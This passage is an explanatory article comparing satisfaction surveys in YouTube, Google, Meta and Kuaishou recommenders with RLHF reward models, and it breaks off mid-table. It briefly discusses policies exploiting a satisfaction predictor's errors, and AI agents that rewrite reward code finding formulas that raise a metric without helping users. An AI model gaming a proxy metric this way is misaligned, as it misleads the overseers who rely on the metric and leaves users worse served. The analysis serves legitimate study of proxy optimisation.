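# Recommender satisfaction surveys and RLHF reward models compared

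## Learning to predict human ratings, then optimising for them

Satisfaction surveys and reward models are both used to steer a machine-learning system by what people say about its outputs. Large video and social platforms ask a few of their users a short question about an item they have just seen, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and use the predictions to decide what to show next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of AI assistants collect human judgements of a language model's responses, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model so that its responses score well.

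### Recommenders and the trouble with engagement

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender as an algorithm that selects from a large stock of items the ones a given user will see. The YouTube homepage and Facebook's News Feed are examples. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) divides the work into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items using little computation, since there may be billions, far too many to examine closely. Ranking gives each remaining candidate a numeric score, meant to capture the value of showing that item to this user at this moment, and sorts by it. Re-ranking adjusts the order for side goals such as variety. The ranking score matters most here because a platform has to take a view of what is valuable in order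 to define it.

Most platforms have ranked items by predicting what users will do with them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, describes the core of a typical ranking function as a weighted sum: the estimated probability of a click times one weight, plus the estimated probability of a like times another, often with hundreds of further terms. Clicks, likes and watch time are engagement signals, records of what users did with an item. They cost almost nothing to collect, and ranking by them works commercially. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over the following three months.

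Engagement signals are harder to interpret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to leave. Longer sessions reliably indicate happier users only if *p* is zero. When *p* is higher, a session can lengthen because the user keeps finding value or because *p* has risen, and session length alone does not distinguish the two. A platform can therefore misread engagement even if, as in this model,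 it cares only about its users' welfare.

Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) ran a field experiment relevant to this theory, reported in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*. They randomly assigned 1,508 users of the film site MovieLens to six recommenders, including one trained to predict star ratings and another trained to predict positive actions, such as clicking for details or adding a film to a wishlist. Users did something positive on 14.7% of front-page views with the action-trained recommender, compared with 7.4% with the rating-trained one. They also gave a low rating or clicked "not interested" on more views, 5.2% compared with 2.0%. Users of the action-trained recommender paged through many more recommendations, and across the experiment such browsing was associated with lower stated satisfaction. However, overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two recommenders.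 With only about 60 answers per question for each recommender, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The gap was plainer on Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that users did not prefer the political tweets the engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

### What a satisfaction survey adds

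An obvious remedy is to ask users directly, as the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou does. A small panel at the bottom of its player asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the panel appears only after the user has watched seven seconds or half the video, so that they have some experience to report. It accompanies about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those panels, which leaves less than one answer for every ten thousand views.

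Surveys yield little data, but they have two advantages over engagement signals. First, a survey answer is about the experience itself, whereas an engagement signal leaves the user's reason unclear. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a user who "likes" a photograph of a celebrity at the Grammys might like the awards, the artist or the dress. Second, the platform can choose at random whom to survey (though not who replies), whereas a small fraction of users typically accounts for most engagement. Stated preferences also have faults. Milli and colleagues examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted and found that it contained less angry and hostile material, but possibly more that agreed with the users' existing opinions.

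One survey answer per ten thousand views is too few to rank a feed, because almost all pairs of user and item have no answer. Platforms therefore train a model to predict satisfaction. *USM* (2024) describes a typical design, in which the model is trained on survey responses to predict satisfaction from features of the user and the item, and its output goes back into the recommender. YouTube's version is well documented, and five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they already used surveys about individual items. The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which corresponds to 4% of the variance. Such weak predictions can still help somewhat across a very large number of ranking decisions, but they are a poor guide to what any one viewer thought.

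### Language models and RLHF

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict text from an enormous collection. It learns a great deal about language and the world this way, but it is trained only to continue text plausibly. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, contrasts this with what people want from an assistant: helpful answers, honest uncertainty, and refusal of harmful requests. These are hard to specify by writing a single correct answer to every prompt, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write the ideal one.

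In RLHF, developers have people compare pairs of the model's responses, usually after the model has had some training on example answers, and then train a reward model on the choices. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this preference data "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". The reward model is commonly a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model's behaviour at the start of this stage.

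*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this procedure to simulated robots and Atari games, before today's chatbots existed. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The experiments used a reward model because the learning algorithm needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to judge directly. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Platforms that collect survey answers similarly have far more decisions to make than judgements to base them on.

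### The three-step pattern

One notation serves for both. Let *x* be the context and *y* the output. For a recommender, *x* is the user, with their history and the circumstances of the visit, and *y* is an item. For a language model, *x* is the prompt and *y* is the response. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the predicted approval of *y* in context *x*. The policy is the system that produces *y* given *x*. Both methods then run as follows:

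1. Collect human judgements on a small sample of outputs.
2. Fit a model *r*(*x*, *y*) that predicts such judgements for any context and output.
3. Optimise the policy so that its outputs have high values of *r*(*x*, *y*).

Li and colleagues write Kuaishou's ranking problem in exactly this form, with the user as context and the video as output, and take the formulas from work on language models.

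The third step, however, works differently in the two cases. A recommender can compute *r* for each candidate and sort by it when choosing what to show. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so its developers use *r* during training, and the finished model can then answer without it. A language model also composes new text rather than picking from existing items, so the harder developers train it towards high scores, the less its responses may resemble anything a rater has judged.

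In both cases the policy optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its builders want. Survey answers are a closer proxy for satisfaction than watch time, but an answer tapped seven seconds into a video may miss what the person would think of the evening as a whole. The predicted answer is in turn a proxy for the survey answer. Similarly, a reward model's score approximates a rater's choice, which approximates the quality of the response. Errors can enter at either step, and more survey answers or comparisons help only with the prediction.

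### Two losses

Fitting *r* requires a loss, a number that is larger the more the prediction disagrees with the human judgement. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the collected judgements. The usual loss depends on whether people rated one output or chose between two.

For a single rating, let *z* be 1 if the user answered "satisfied" and 0 if "dissatisfied". The score *r*(*x*, *y*) can be any positive or negative number, and the logistic function σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)) converts it into a probability, with a score of 0 becoming 50%. The logistic loss is

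L = −[ *z* · log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*)) + (1 − *z*) · log(1 − σ(*r*(*x*, *y*))) ]

where log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for any given answer: the first if the user was satisfied, the second if not. Zhao and colleagues used this loss to predict actions on MovieLens, and Lambert gives it for reward models that judge whether a single solution is correct.

Suppose a user has watched a video on bicycle repair and the predictor's score is 1.2. Then σ(1.2) is 0.77, a 77% chance of "satisfied". If the user answers "satisfied", the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. If the answer is "dissatisfied", the loss is −log 0.23, or 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is σ(*r*) − *z*, so "satisfied" pushes the score up with a strength of 0.23 and "dissatisfied" pushes it down with a strength of 0.77. Over many similar views of which 60% end in "satisfied", the average loss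 is lowest when σ(*r*) equals 0.6, at a score of about 0.41, so a score has a meaning on its own, as an estimate of the chance of "satisfied".

For a choice between two responses to the same prompt, write *y*⁺ for the one the rater chose and *y*⁻ for the one the rater rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, takes the probability of that choice to be σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)). The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of what happened:

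L = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) )

Christiano and colleagues liken the reward model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the reward model gives 2.0 to a clear response and 0.5 to a vague one. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the loss is 0.20 if the rater picks the clear response and 1.70 if the rater picks the vague one. Subtracting ten from both scores gives −8.0 and −9.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so both losses are unchanged. The same holds for any constant added to every score for a given prompt, because it cancels in the subtraction.

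A comparison therefore cannot show whether either response was good. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Two "dissatisfied" ratings would have shown that neither was good. The missing constant doesn't matter when picking the best response to one prompt, but it does when judging whether that response was good enough, or whether users are happier this month than last.

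The cancellation also helps by removing differences in raters' strictness. A harsh rater and a generous one may disagree about whether a response is satisfactory but still agree on which of two is better. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and much of the field has since kept using comparisons because of worries that scores are noisy and badly calibrated.

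Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, think the field has given up too much for this convenience. Correcting a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice may each win nearly every comparison, so a record of wins gives them equal weight. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can pick the most preferred model in every case. The problem arises because training trades off performance on some prompts against performance on others. In one run they tracked, 27% of 100 held-out examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better response, which took raters roughly 6 to 10% longer. The theorem concerns the worst case, and hypothetical payments are a rough measure, but comparisons do leave out how much better one response is than another. A yes-or-no satisfaction survey has a similar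 gap, since it records both a mildly pleased viewer and a delighted one as *z* = 1.

The two methods are closely related in theory. It is harder to say how similar they are in working products, and whether experience with one applies to the other. Cunningham and colleagues remark that predicting survey answers is "no different in principle from predicting engagement". If the similarity goes no further than that, satisfaction predictors and reward models may have little in common beyond ordinary supervised learning, and the platforms' history would hold no special lessons for AI assistants. Evidence of a closer relationship has to come from what happened when companies built these systems and optimised against them.

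## YouTube and Google: predicted survey answers as a reward

YouTube's engineers turned to surveys after two engagement signals, clicks and watch time, had proved inadequate. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering who had worked on the recommender for more than a decade, recounted the history in a September 2021 post on YouTube's blog. In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity and put them on one "Trending" page, which few people watched. It then introduced personal recommendations based on clicks, but by 2011 the company had learned that people often click on a video without really watching it. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on several promising thumbnails and finds only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. A system that counts clicks would record each of those videos as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch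 time, which distinguishes twenty minutes spent on highlights from a few seconds spent on commentary. Views immediately fell by 20%, which the company accepted.

Watch time does not show whether viewers thought their time was well spent. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By contrast, Arab News reported in 2017 that Jim McFadden, an engineer on the same system, had watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it was very good. YouTube's data did not show how much he had liked it.

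YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and to give a reason if the rating is low or high. It counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five, so a three-star rating is treated the same as a one-star rating. Someone who spends 30 minutes on a three-star video and 10 minutes on a five-star one has 40 minutes of watch time but 10 minutes of valued watchtime. The measure still counts minutes, so 40 minutes spent on a four-star video counts four times as much as 10 minutes spent on a five-star one.

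Most viewers never rate what they watch, so YouTube trained a model to predict satisfaction from the survey answers it had. YouTube holds some answers back from training and compares them with the model's predictions. This check can detect whether the model has memorised its training data or gone out of date. It can't test whether the predictions are accurate for viewers who never answer, and their opinions may differ from those of viewers who do. Goodrow gives no figure for the model's accuracy.

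The system then combines these predictions with many other signals, and Goodrow says the importance of each depends on the person. If someone shares every video, including those they rate at one or two stars, the system learns to give their shares little weight. Survey answers therefore also help the system interpret a user's other actions. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, gave a similar account in a September 2026 interview covered by PPC Land, a marketing news site. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said. A viewer may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes, and surveys help distinguish that time from time the viewer enjoyed. He added that the weights change with the device and the moment. A like may carry more information on a phone, where tapping is easy, than on a television. Neither man published any weights, so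 outsiders cannot tell how much a predicted survey answer raises a video's ranking.

### When a satisfied viewer is misinformed

Goodrow concedes in the same post that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still does not want to recommend them. In the 2017 report, YouTube executives had already acknowledged that if a user rated a video about a faked moon landing among the best of the week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said then that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things."

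More survey answers would not help here, since the prediction may already be perfectly accurate. YouTube wants quality as well as satisfaction, and a viewer can be satisfied with a poor video. Goodrow points out that in surveys, only a very small portion of viewers find borderline videos, those that come close to breaking the site's rules, satisfying. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid material, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. So for most people, satisfaction and quality go together. But a personalised predictor estimates each viewer's own answer, so it would still send flat-earth videos to the people who rate them highly, even if most viewers dislike them.

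YouTube's remedy was to train other models on the judgements of outside evaluators. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019, these evaluators assess videos under public guidelines. Each video receives up to nine opinions, and some subjects require certified experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments. YouTube trains classifiers on the evaluators' consensus and applies them to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. Goodrow describes two scores. The first measures authority, based on questions such as what expertise the subject needs and what reputation the speaker has. On news and information topics, YouTube promotes videos with high authority scores. The second estimates how likely a video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation. Evaluators judge this by whether the video is inaccurate, deceptive,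 intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube demotes any video that the classifiers mark as borderline. Goodrow writes that clicks, watch time, surveys and likes "can be overruled" by the company's responsibility to its users and to society.

The classifiers follow the same three steps as the satisfaction predictor, but with different people and a different question. Viewers report on their own experience, so the satisfaction predictor needs information about both the user and the video. An evaluator applies written standards to the video, and the answer should be much the same whoever is watching. In this respect the evaluators resemble the hired raters of RLHF more than the survey respondents. YouTube gave the evaluators' judgements precedence over viewers' satisfaction instead of averaging the two, at least for the content it had decided to limit. A two-page summary from YouTube also separates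 them, listing surveys and likes as signals of satisfaction and the demotion of borderline videos under responsibility.

According to YouTube's figures, the demotions worked. Between January and autumn 2019 the company made more than 30 changes, and US watch time of borderline videos that came from recommendations, excluding channels the viewer subscribed to, fell by 70% on average. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked this independently in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. They collected more than 8 million "watch next" recommendations over 15 months, starting from over a thousand news and information channels, and used a classifier to identify conspiracy videos. The estimated share fell from a peak of almost 10% in late 2018 to about 3% in early June 2019, which they consider mostly consistent with YouTube's claims. But when they gave more weight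 to recommendations beside popular videos, the share had been rising again since May 2019, and by the end conspiracy videos were only 40% less common than when YouTube announced the measures. They also found few recommendations for the three subjects named in YouTube's announcement (flat-earth claims, miracle cures and the 9/11 attacks), while other conspiracy theories still appeared regularly. About a fifth of the videos their classifier flagged were not conspiratorial. They also collected recommendations without a viewing history, so the audit cannot show what YouTube recommended to committed believers, for whom a satisfaction predictor would do the most harm.

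There was some effect beyond YouTube. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that sharing of conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending trended downward on Twitter and Reddit, although overall sharing from conspiracy-oriented channels increased.

### A recommender with two heads

YouTube's public descriptions of its recommender do not isolate the effect of predicted survey answers. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, isolates that effect on a large commercial platform that it does not name. The work started with surveys that asked users to rate, from one to five, an item sampled from their recent history. The platform showed the surveys uniformly to all users, but only around 2% responded, and roughly one in thousands of recorded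 interactions had an answer.

The researchers first checked whether the survey answers contained information that behaviour did not. For more than two million interactions with survey answers, they compared the rating with the completion ratio, the share of an item's length that the user stayed for. Higher ratings went with a higher median completion ratio, but the ratios varied widely among items with the same rating, and interactions with the same completion ratio had very different ratings.

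The system they wanted to improve was a policy trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. A neural network reads the user's history in order, adds context such as the time of day and the type of device, and produces a list of numbers that represents the user's state. Each item has its own list of numbers. The better an item's list matches the user's, the higher the probability that the policy recommends it. Training works through logs of past recommendations and, for each one, changes the network's weights θ by an amount proportional to

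[ π(*y* | *x*) / β(*y* | *x*) ] · R · ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy recommends item *y* in context *x*, and R is the reward. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that recommendation more likely. A large reward therefore gives a strong push towards recommending similar items to similar users, and a reward of zero gives no push. Because the probabilities must add up to one, items with zero reward become less likely as others become more likely. The fraction at the front corrects for the logs coming from earlier policies, written β, which chose items at different rates from the policy in training.

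Training a recommender with predicted survey answers as the reward is closer to RLHF than the usual practice of scoring and sorting candidates, since the trained policy can propose items without computing the reward. The recommender's task is probably safer than a language model's, however, because it learns from items that users have already consumed, and the surveys cover the same kind of items.

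Christakopoulou and colleagues added the satisfaction predictor as a second "head" on the policy network, a set of extra layers with its own output. Both heads use the same representations of users and items. The policy has far more training data than the predictor, so it can learn to infer users' tastes from their histories, and the predictor can build on those representations with only a few survey answers. The predictor's head combines the user's and item's representations to estimate the probability that the user would give the item four or five stars. User studies had shown that people regard only those ratings as satisfying. The head is trained with the logistic loss for single ratings.

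Neural networks learn by passing a gradient, a record of how each weight should change to reduce the error, backwards from the output through the layers. Sharing layers is therefore also risky: if the predictor's gradient reached them, a small and noisy set of survey answers could disturb the representations that every recommendation depends on. The researchers stopped the gradient at the boundary, so the predictor reads the shared representations but cannot change them. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues later gave survey answers a small set of their own weights in the lower layers, so that the answers could influence the representation of users and items without altering the main weights. They also criticise methods that train a satisfaction model offline and then pass its predictions to another system, because such methods adapt slowly to new answers. The Google design partly meets this objection,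 since it trains both heads together.

### Training the satisfaction predictor

Most of the survey answers were favourable. The researchers suggest this may be because people tend to answer about items they liked very much. A model trained on such data can do quite well by predicting that everyone will be satisfied with everything. To prevent this, the researchers gave each answer of one, two or three stars extra weight in the loss. Weights of 3 and 5 worked best on held-out data, measured by how reliably the model ranked satisfied answers above dissatisfied ones. Heavier weights made the predictor less accurate and harmed the policy.

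Giving dissatisfied answers extra weight distorts the predicted probabilities, so the researchers corrected them afterwards to match the real balance of answers. Suppose 80% of users who answer about a certain kind of item are satisfied. If each dissatisfied answer counts five times, there are 80 satisfied answers against the equivalent of 100 dissatisfied ones, so the model's best estimate is 80/180, or 44%. Multiplying the odds by five brings the estimate back to 80%. The correction matters a great deal because this reward contains a fixed threshold. However, it restores only the balance among users who answer, which may differ from the balance among all users.

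The researchers also compared different inputs to the predictor. The time a user spent on an item predicted their rating less well than the item's identity did, but adding time to the item's identity and creator helped considerably. Combining the user's state with the item features worked best, though the user's state alone predicted the answers as well as all the item features together. This suggests that much of what the model can predict concerns the person and the occasion, such as how generous someone is with stars. That information is of limited use for choosing between two items for the same person, and star ratings, unlike comparisons, do not cancel it out.

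A predictor that has just started training makes poor predictions, and its errors would go straight into the reward. The researchers therefore trained the policy on engagement alone at first, and added predicted satisfaction to the reward only once the predictor was working properly.

### Engagement multiplied by satisfaction

The new reward is a product:

R = E · *s*(*p*)

*E* is the platform's existing engagement reward, *p* is the predicted probability that the user was satisfied, and *s* is a function that turns this probability into a multiplier. The simplest multiplier is *p* itself. The researchers preferred a hinge, which uses *p* when it is above 0.75 and zero otherwise.

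Suppose a user spent 10 minutes on one video, with a predicted satisfaction of 0.8, and 12 minutes on another, with 0.7. Taking minutes as the engagement reward and ignoring anything the user watched later, the three possible rewards are:

| Reward | 10 minutes, *p* = 0.8 | 12 minutes, *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | 10 | 12 |
| Engagement times *p* | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Engagement times *p*, with the hinge | 8.0 | 0 |

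Simple multiplication narrows the longer video's lead but does not remove it. The hinge reverses the order, because the longer video then gets no reward for its 12 minutes.

In live tests, multiplying by *p* reduced engagement with unsatisfying items but did not significantly increase engagement with satisfying ones. The hinge reduced the first and increased the second. Christakopoulou and colleagues explain that the policy needs a clear distinction between highly satisfying items and merely acceptable ones. Most predictions were fairly high, so plain multiplication changed the relative rewards only a little. Raising the satisfaction term to a power greater than one, which widens the differences, helped slightly with plain multiplication but made no significant difference with the hinge.

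Multiplying the engagement reward by predicted satisfaction can reduce the credit for time spent but never raise it above the original reward. A 3-minute video that the user almost certainly loved earns less than 3 points, still far below the 10-minute video above. Like valued watchtime, this method filters engagement rather than measuring satisfaction in its own right.

The hinge also drops abruptly to zero below its threshold. Ten minutes at a probability of 0.76 earn 7.6 points, and ten minutes at 0.74 earn none, though no predictor can reliably tell the two apart. Such errors may largely even out over millions of interactions, but a consistent bias would not. The threshold is the same for everyone, so predictions for a viewer who seldom gives four stars will fall below it more often. Much of that viewer's history then produces no reward, and the policy learns less about what such viewers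 like. Christakopoulou and colleagues do not report results for these users, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### The month-long test

The researchers compared the two rewards in a live A/B test, which assigned users at random to one of two policies and ran for over a month on a fixed set of traffic. One policy was trained on engagement alone, and the other used the satisfaction predictor and the hinge. Both kept learning from data less than a day old. Each policy was one of several candidate generators, and a separate ranking model chose the final list shown to users, so even a large improvement in the policy would have had a diluted effect.

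| Measure | Change | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% | a model's predictions and users' behaviour |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% | a model's predictions and users' behaviour |
| Five-star answers | +0.48% | survey answers |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% | survey answers |
| Likes | +0.53% | users' actions |
| Dislikes | −1.11% | users' actions |
| Dismissals | −3.03% | users' actions |

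The changes are small, as expected from altering one source of candidates on a mature platform, and all are in the desired direction. Some are better evidence than others.

The main result is the change in satisfied and unsatisfying engagement, and both figures depend on a model's estimates of satisfaction. The surveys had a 2% response rate, so real answers covered only a tiny fraction of what users watched. The researchers instead used another satisfaction predictor to estimate an answer for every interaction, and combined these estimates with the engagement they observed. They call the estimates "ground truth" scores, although no user gave them.

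Keeping this second model separate from the one in the reward was important. Suppose the first model wrongly assigns a high probability to videos with solemn narration, and the policy learns to recommend more of them. If the same model then measures the outcome, the same error will make satisfaction appear to have risen. The second model has different inputs and a different design, so it has a fair chance of not sharing the error.

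*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a later case from Pinterest, a test of two filters that removed items if a model's score for a certain kind of content was too high. According to a metric based on the same scores, that content fell by 27% with one filter and 36% with the other. According to labels from a large language model, which Pinterest uses as its reference, it fell by 19% and 24%. The metric exaggerated both effects even though Pinterest had calibrated it against such labels. Two cases with sizeable margins of error are weak evidence, and chance may explain part of the gap, but one would expect such a gap when the same score is used both to make a change and to measure it.

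Google kept the measuring model's predictions out of the reward partly for practical reasons. Christakopoulou and colleagues cite the complexity of the infrastructure and the need for fresh data. The two models were not fully independent, since both predicted answers to satisfaction surveys, so neither could correct for anything the surveys miss. In the live test, predicting whether an item was satisfying worked better than predicting the exact number of stars. The researchers suspect this was because the measuring model had been trained with a similar loss. If so, some of the gain may have come from matching the metric more closely rather than from pleasing users more.

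The survey answers avoid this problem, since users gave them directly. But the researchers report no margin of error for them and do not say whether the two groups were equally likely to answer. Unequal response rates can bias the comparison even when users are assigned to groups at random. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated an A/B test in which both groups were equally satisfied, but 15% of one and 9% of the other answered the survey, and willingness to answer was related to satisfaction. A simple comparison of the answers showed a false difference of seven percentage points.

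Likes, dislikes and dismissals are the most useful check, because the satisfaction predictor used none of them as inputs or labels. There is no obvious reason why a policy that had only learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes would cut dismissals by 3%. Most users never press these buttons, so the evidence comes from an active minority, but it makes it likely that the new reward produced recommendations that people liked slightly better for at least a month. The study gives no figures on whether users came back more often or were happier with the platform as a whole.

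### Automating the choice of reward

Much of the work in this study went into details of the reward, such as using a product instead of a sum, a hinge instead of a straight line, and a threshold of 0.75. On YouTube, AI agents now do part of that work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model trained by reinforcement learning on "an engineered proxy objective". Agents built on Google's Gemini models propose changes to it. One agent, which specialises in rewards, queries the logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and then rewrites the code that defines the reward. Another chooses the most promising candidates for live experiments. Several of the resulting changes have gone into production.

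Designing rewards is harder to automate than designing other parts of the system. An agent can judge a new learning algorithm by whether it reaches a lower loss than the old one, but changing the reward also changes the loss, so the old and new values are no longer comparable. Agents that design rewards for simulated robots can quickly see whether the robot succeeds. Wang and colleagues write that recommenders "lack a clear oracle for user satisfaction", and the live measurements used instead take days or weeks to arrive. The agents therefore screen their ideas against quicker proxies in the logs before testing a few on real users.

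The final decision in this arrangement depends on live metrics, which Wang and colleagues do not name. They describe the aim as long-term user satisfaction when stating the problem, but as long-term engagement when summarising what the agents' rewards target. The difference matters more as the search gets faster. Agents that try many reward formulas are more likely than an engineer who tries a handful to find one that raises the metric without helping users, and they would have no reason to reject it based on the metric alone.

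## Meta: survey predictions as an adjustment to the ranking score

Google put predicted satisfaction into the reward that trained its recommender. Meta instead leaves its main ranking model unchanged, predicts survey answers with a small separate model, and moves videos up or down according to the predictions. Meta researchers and engineers described two such systems in 2026.

Facebook had by then been ranking with survey answers for a decade. Zhang and Chen (2016), in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, wrote that the company asked tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them. News Feed would then rank stories higher if a user was likely both to rate them highly and to engage with them. In 2019 Facebook added the question "Is this post worth your time?", and Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback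 Into News Feed Ranking*, announced tests of further questions, such as whether a post was inspirational. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. But several participants in their workshop thought the question set a low bar, since the answers hardly separate posts somewhat worth someone's time from posts well worth it, and both of the newer systems use other questions.

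### UTIS: matching a user's interests

The User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model works on Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos. Every day, Meta asks one question in a random sample of viewing sessions: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Thousands of users answer each day, on a scale from one to five. Meta's research found that a match depends on audio, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic. For example, a keen cook may find a cooking video a poor match because the presenter shouts.

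Meta weights the answers to correct for nonresponse bias, the error caused when people who answer differ from people who do not. For example, if newcomers answer half as often as long-time users, each newcomer's answer can count twice. Meta then converts the five-point answers to yes or no, which removes some noise, but it does not say which answers count as yes.

The main ranking model already estimates many things about each video, such as the chance that the user will like or share it. UTIS is a small layer that combines these estimates with some features of the user and the video to estimate the probability that the user would report a match. As in Google's design, the layer can be trained on few survey answers because it builds on what a much larger model has already learned. It might learn, for instance, that a long predicted watch time means little when the predicted chance of a like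 is low.

Google's satisfaction predictor used the policy network's internal representations of users and items as input. UTIS relies more on final predictions of behaviour, such as likes, shares and watch time. If those predictions are the same for two videos, only the added features can give them different scores. Meta therefore uses the survey answers largely to interpret engagement, much as Goodrow said YouTube did.

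Meta compared UTIS with the heuristic rule it had previously used to identify users' interests:

| Measure | Meaning | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all answers predicted correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | share of confirmed matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures also show that users reported a match in about 39% of their answers. For any given number of matches, precision and recall determine the number of errors, and only a share near 39% gives the reported accuracy in both columns. Out of 1,000 answers, about 393 would be matches. The old rule would find 178 of them and wrongly flag 191 other videos, while UTIS would find 260 and wrongly flag 151.

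A model that always answered "no match" would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. UTIS beats that by about eleven percentage points, so it has learned something, but the old rule was a weak baseline. Comparing UTIS with the main model's own engagement predictions would have been more useful, since a simple formula based on predicted watch time and likes might have done nearly as well. Without that comparison, the offline results do not show how much the surveys added.

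Meta uses the UTIS model at two stages of recommendation. In the final ranking, videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost and those with low predicted interest move down. At the earlier stage, which gathers candidate videos, Meta uses UTIS to revise its profile of each user's interests and trains some retrieval models on UTIS predictions. This second use is riskier because a retrieval model trained on predictions reproduces their errors, and the final ranking cannot include a video that was never a candidate.

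In live tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The ratings came from users rather than from a model's estimates, which makes them better evidence than Google's main result. However, if users were answering the same question whose answers UTIS predicts, the ratings show only that the system delivers videos people call a good match, which leaves open whether a good match is the right aim. Meta gives no margins of error or duration for the tests, doesn't define total engagement, and reports gains in retention without a number. The 5.2% rise in engagement is also surprisingly large for a modest adjustment on a mature platform.

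Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the survey prediction now has. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explanation updated in June 2026, lists ten of the significant predictions behind the feed. All ten predict behaviour, such as how long someone will watch a reel or whether they will hide it, rather than survey answers. The list is incomplete, so UTIS may well still be in use, but its absence is consistent with the survey prediction being an adjustment to a ranking based mainly on engagement.

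### Retentive Relevance: a question chosen to predict return

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, began with retention and looked for a survey question that would predict it. Retention matters a great deal to Meta, and *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on ranking in Instagram's feed, describes sessions and daily active users as the company's core measures of it. At the 2024 workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictors correlated with long-term retention but that others did not, depending on the wording and on how they defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

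The researchers, all at Meta, compared three questions on a large social media platform that they do not name:

| Question | What it asks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
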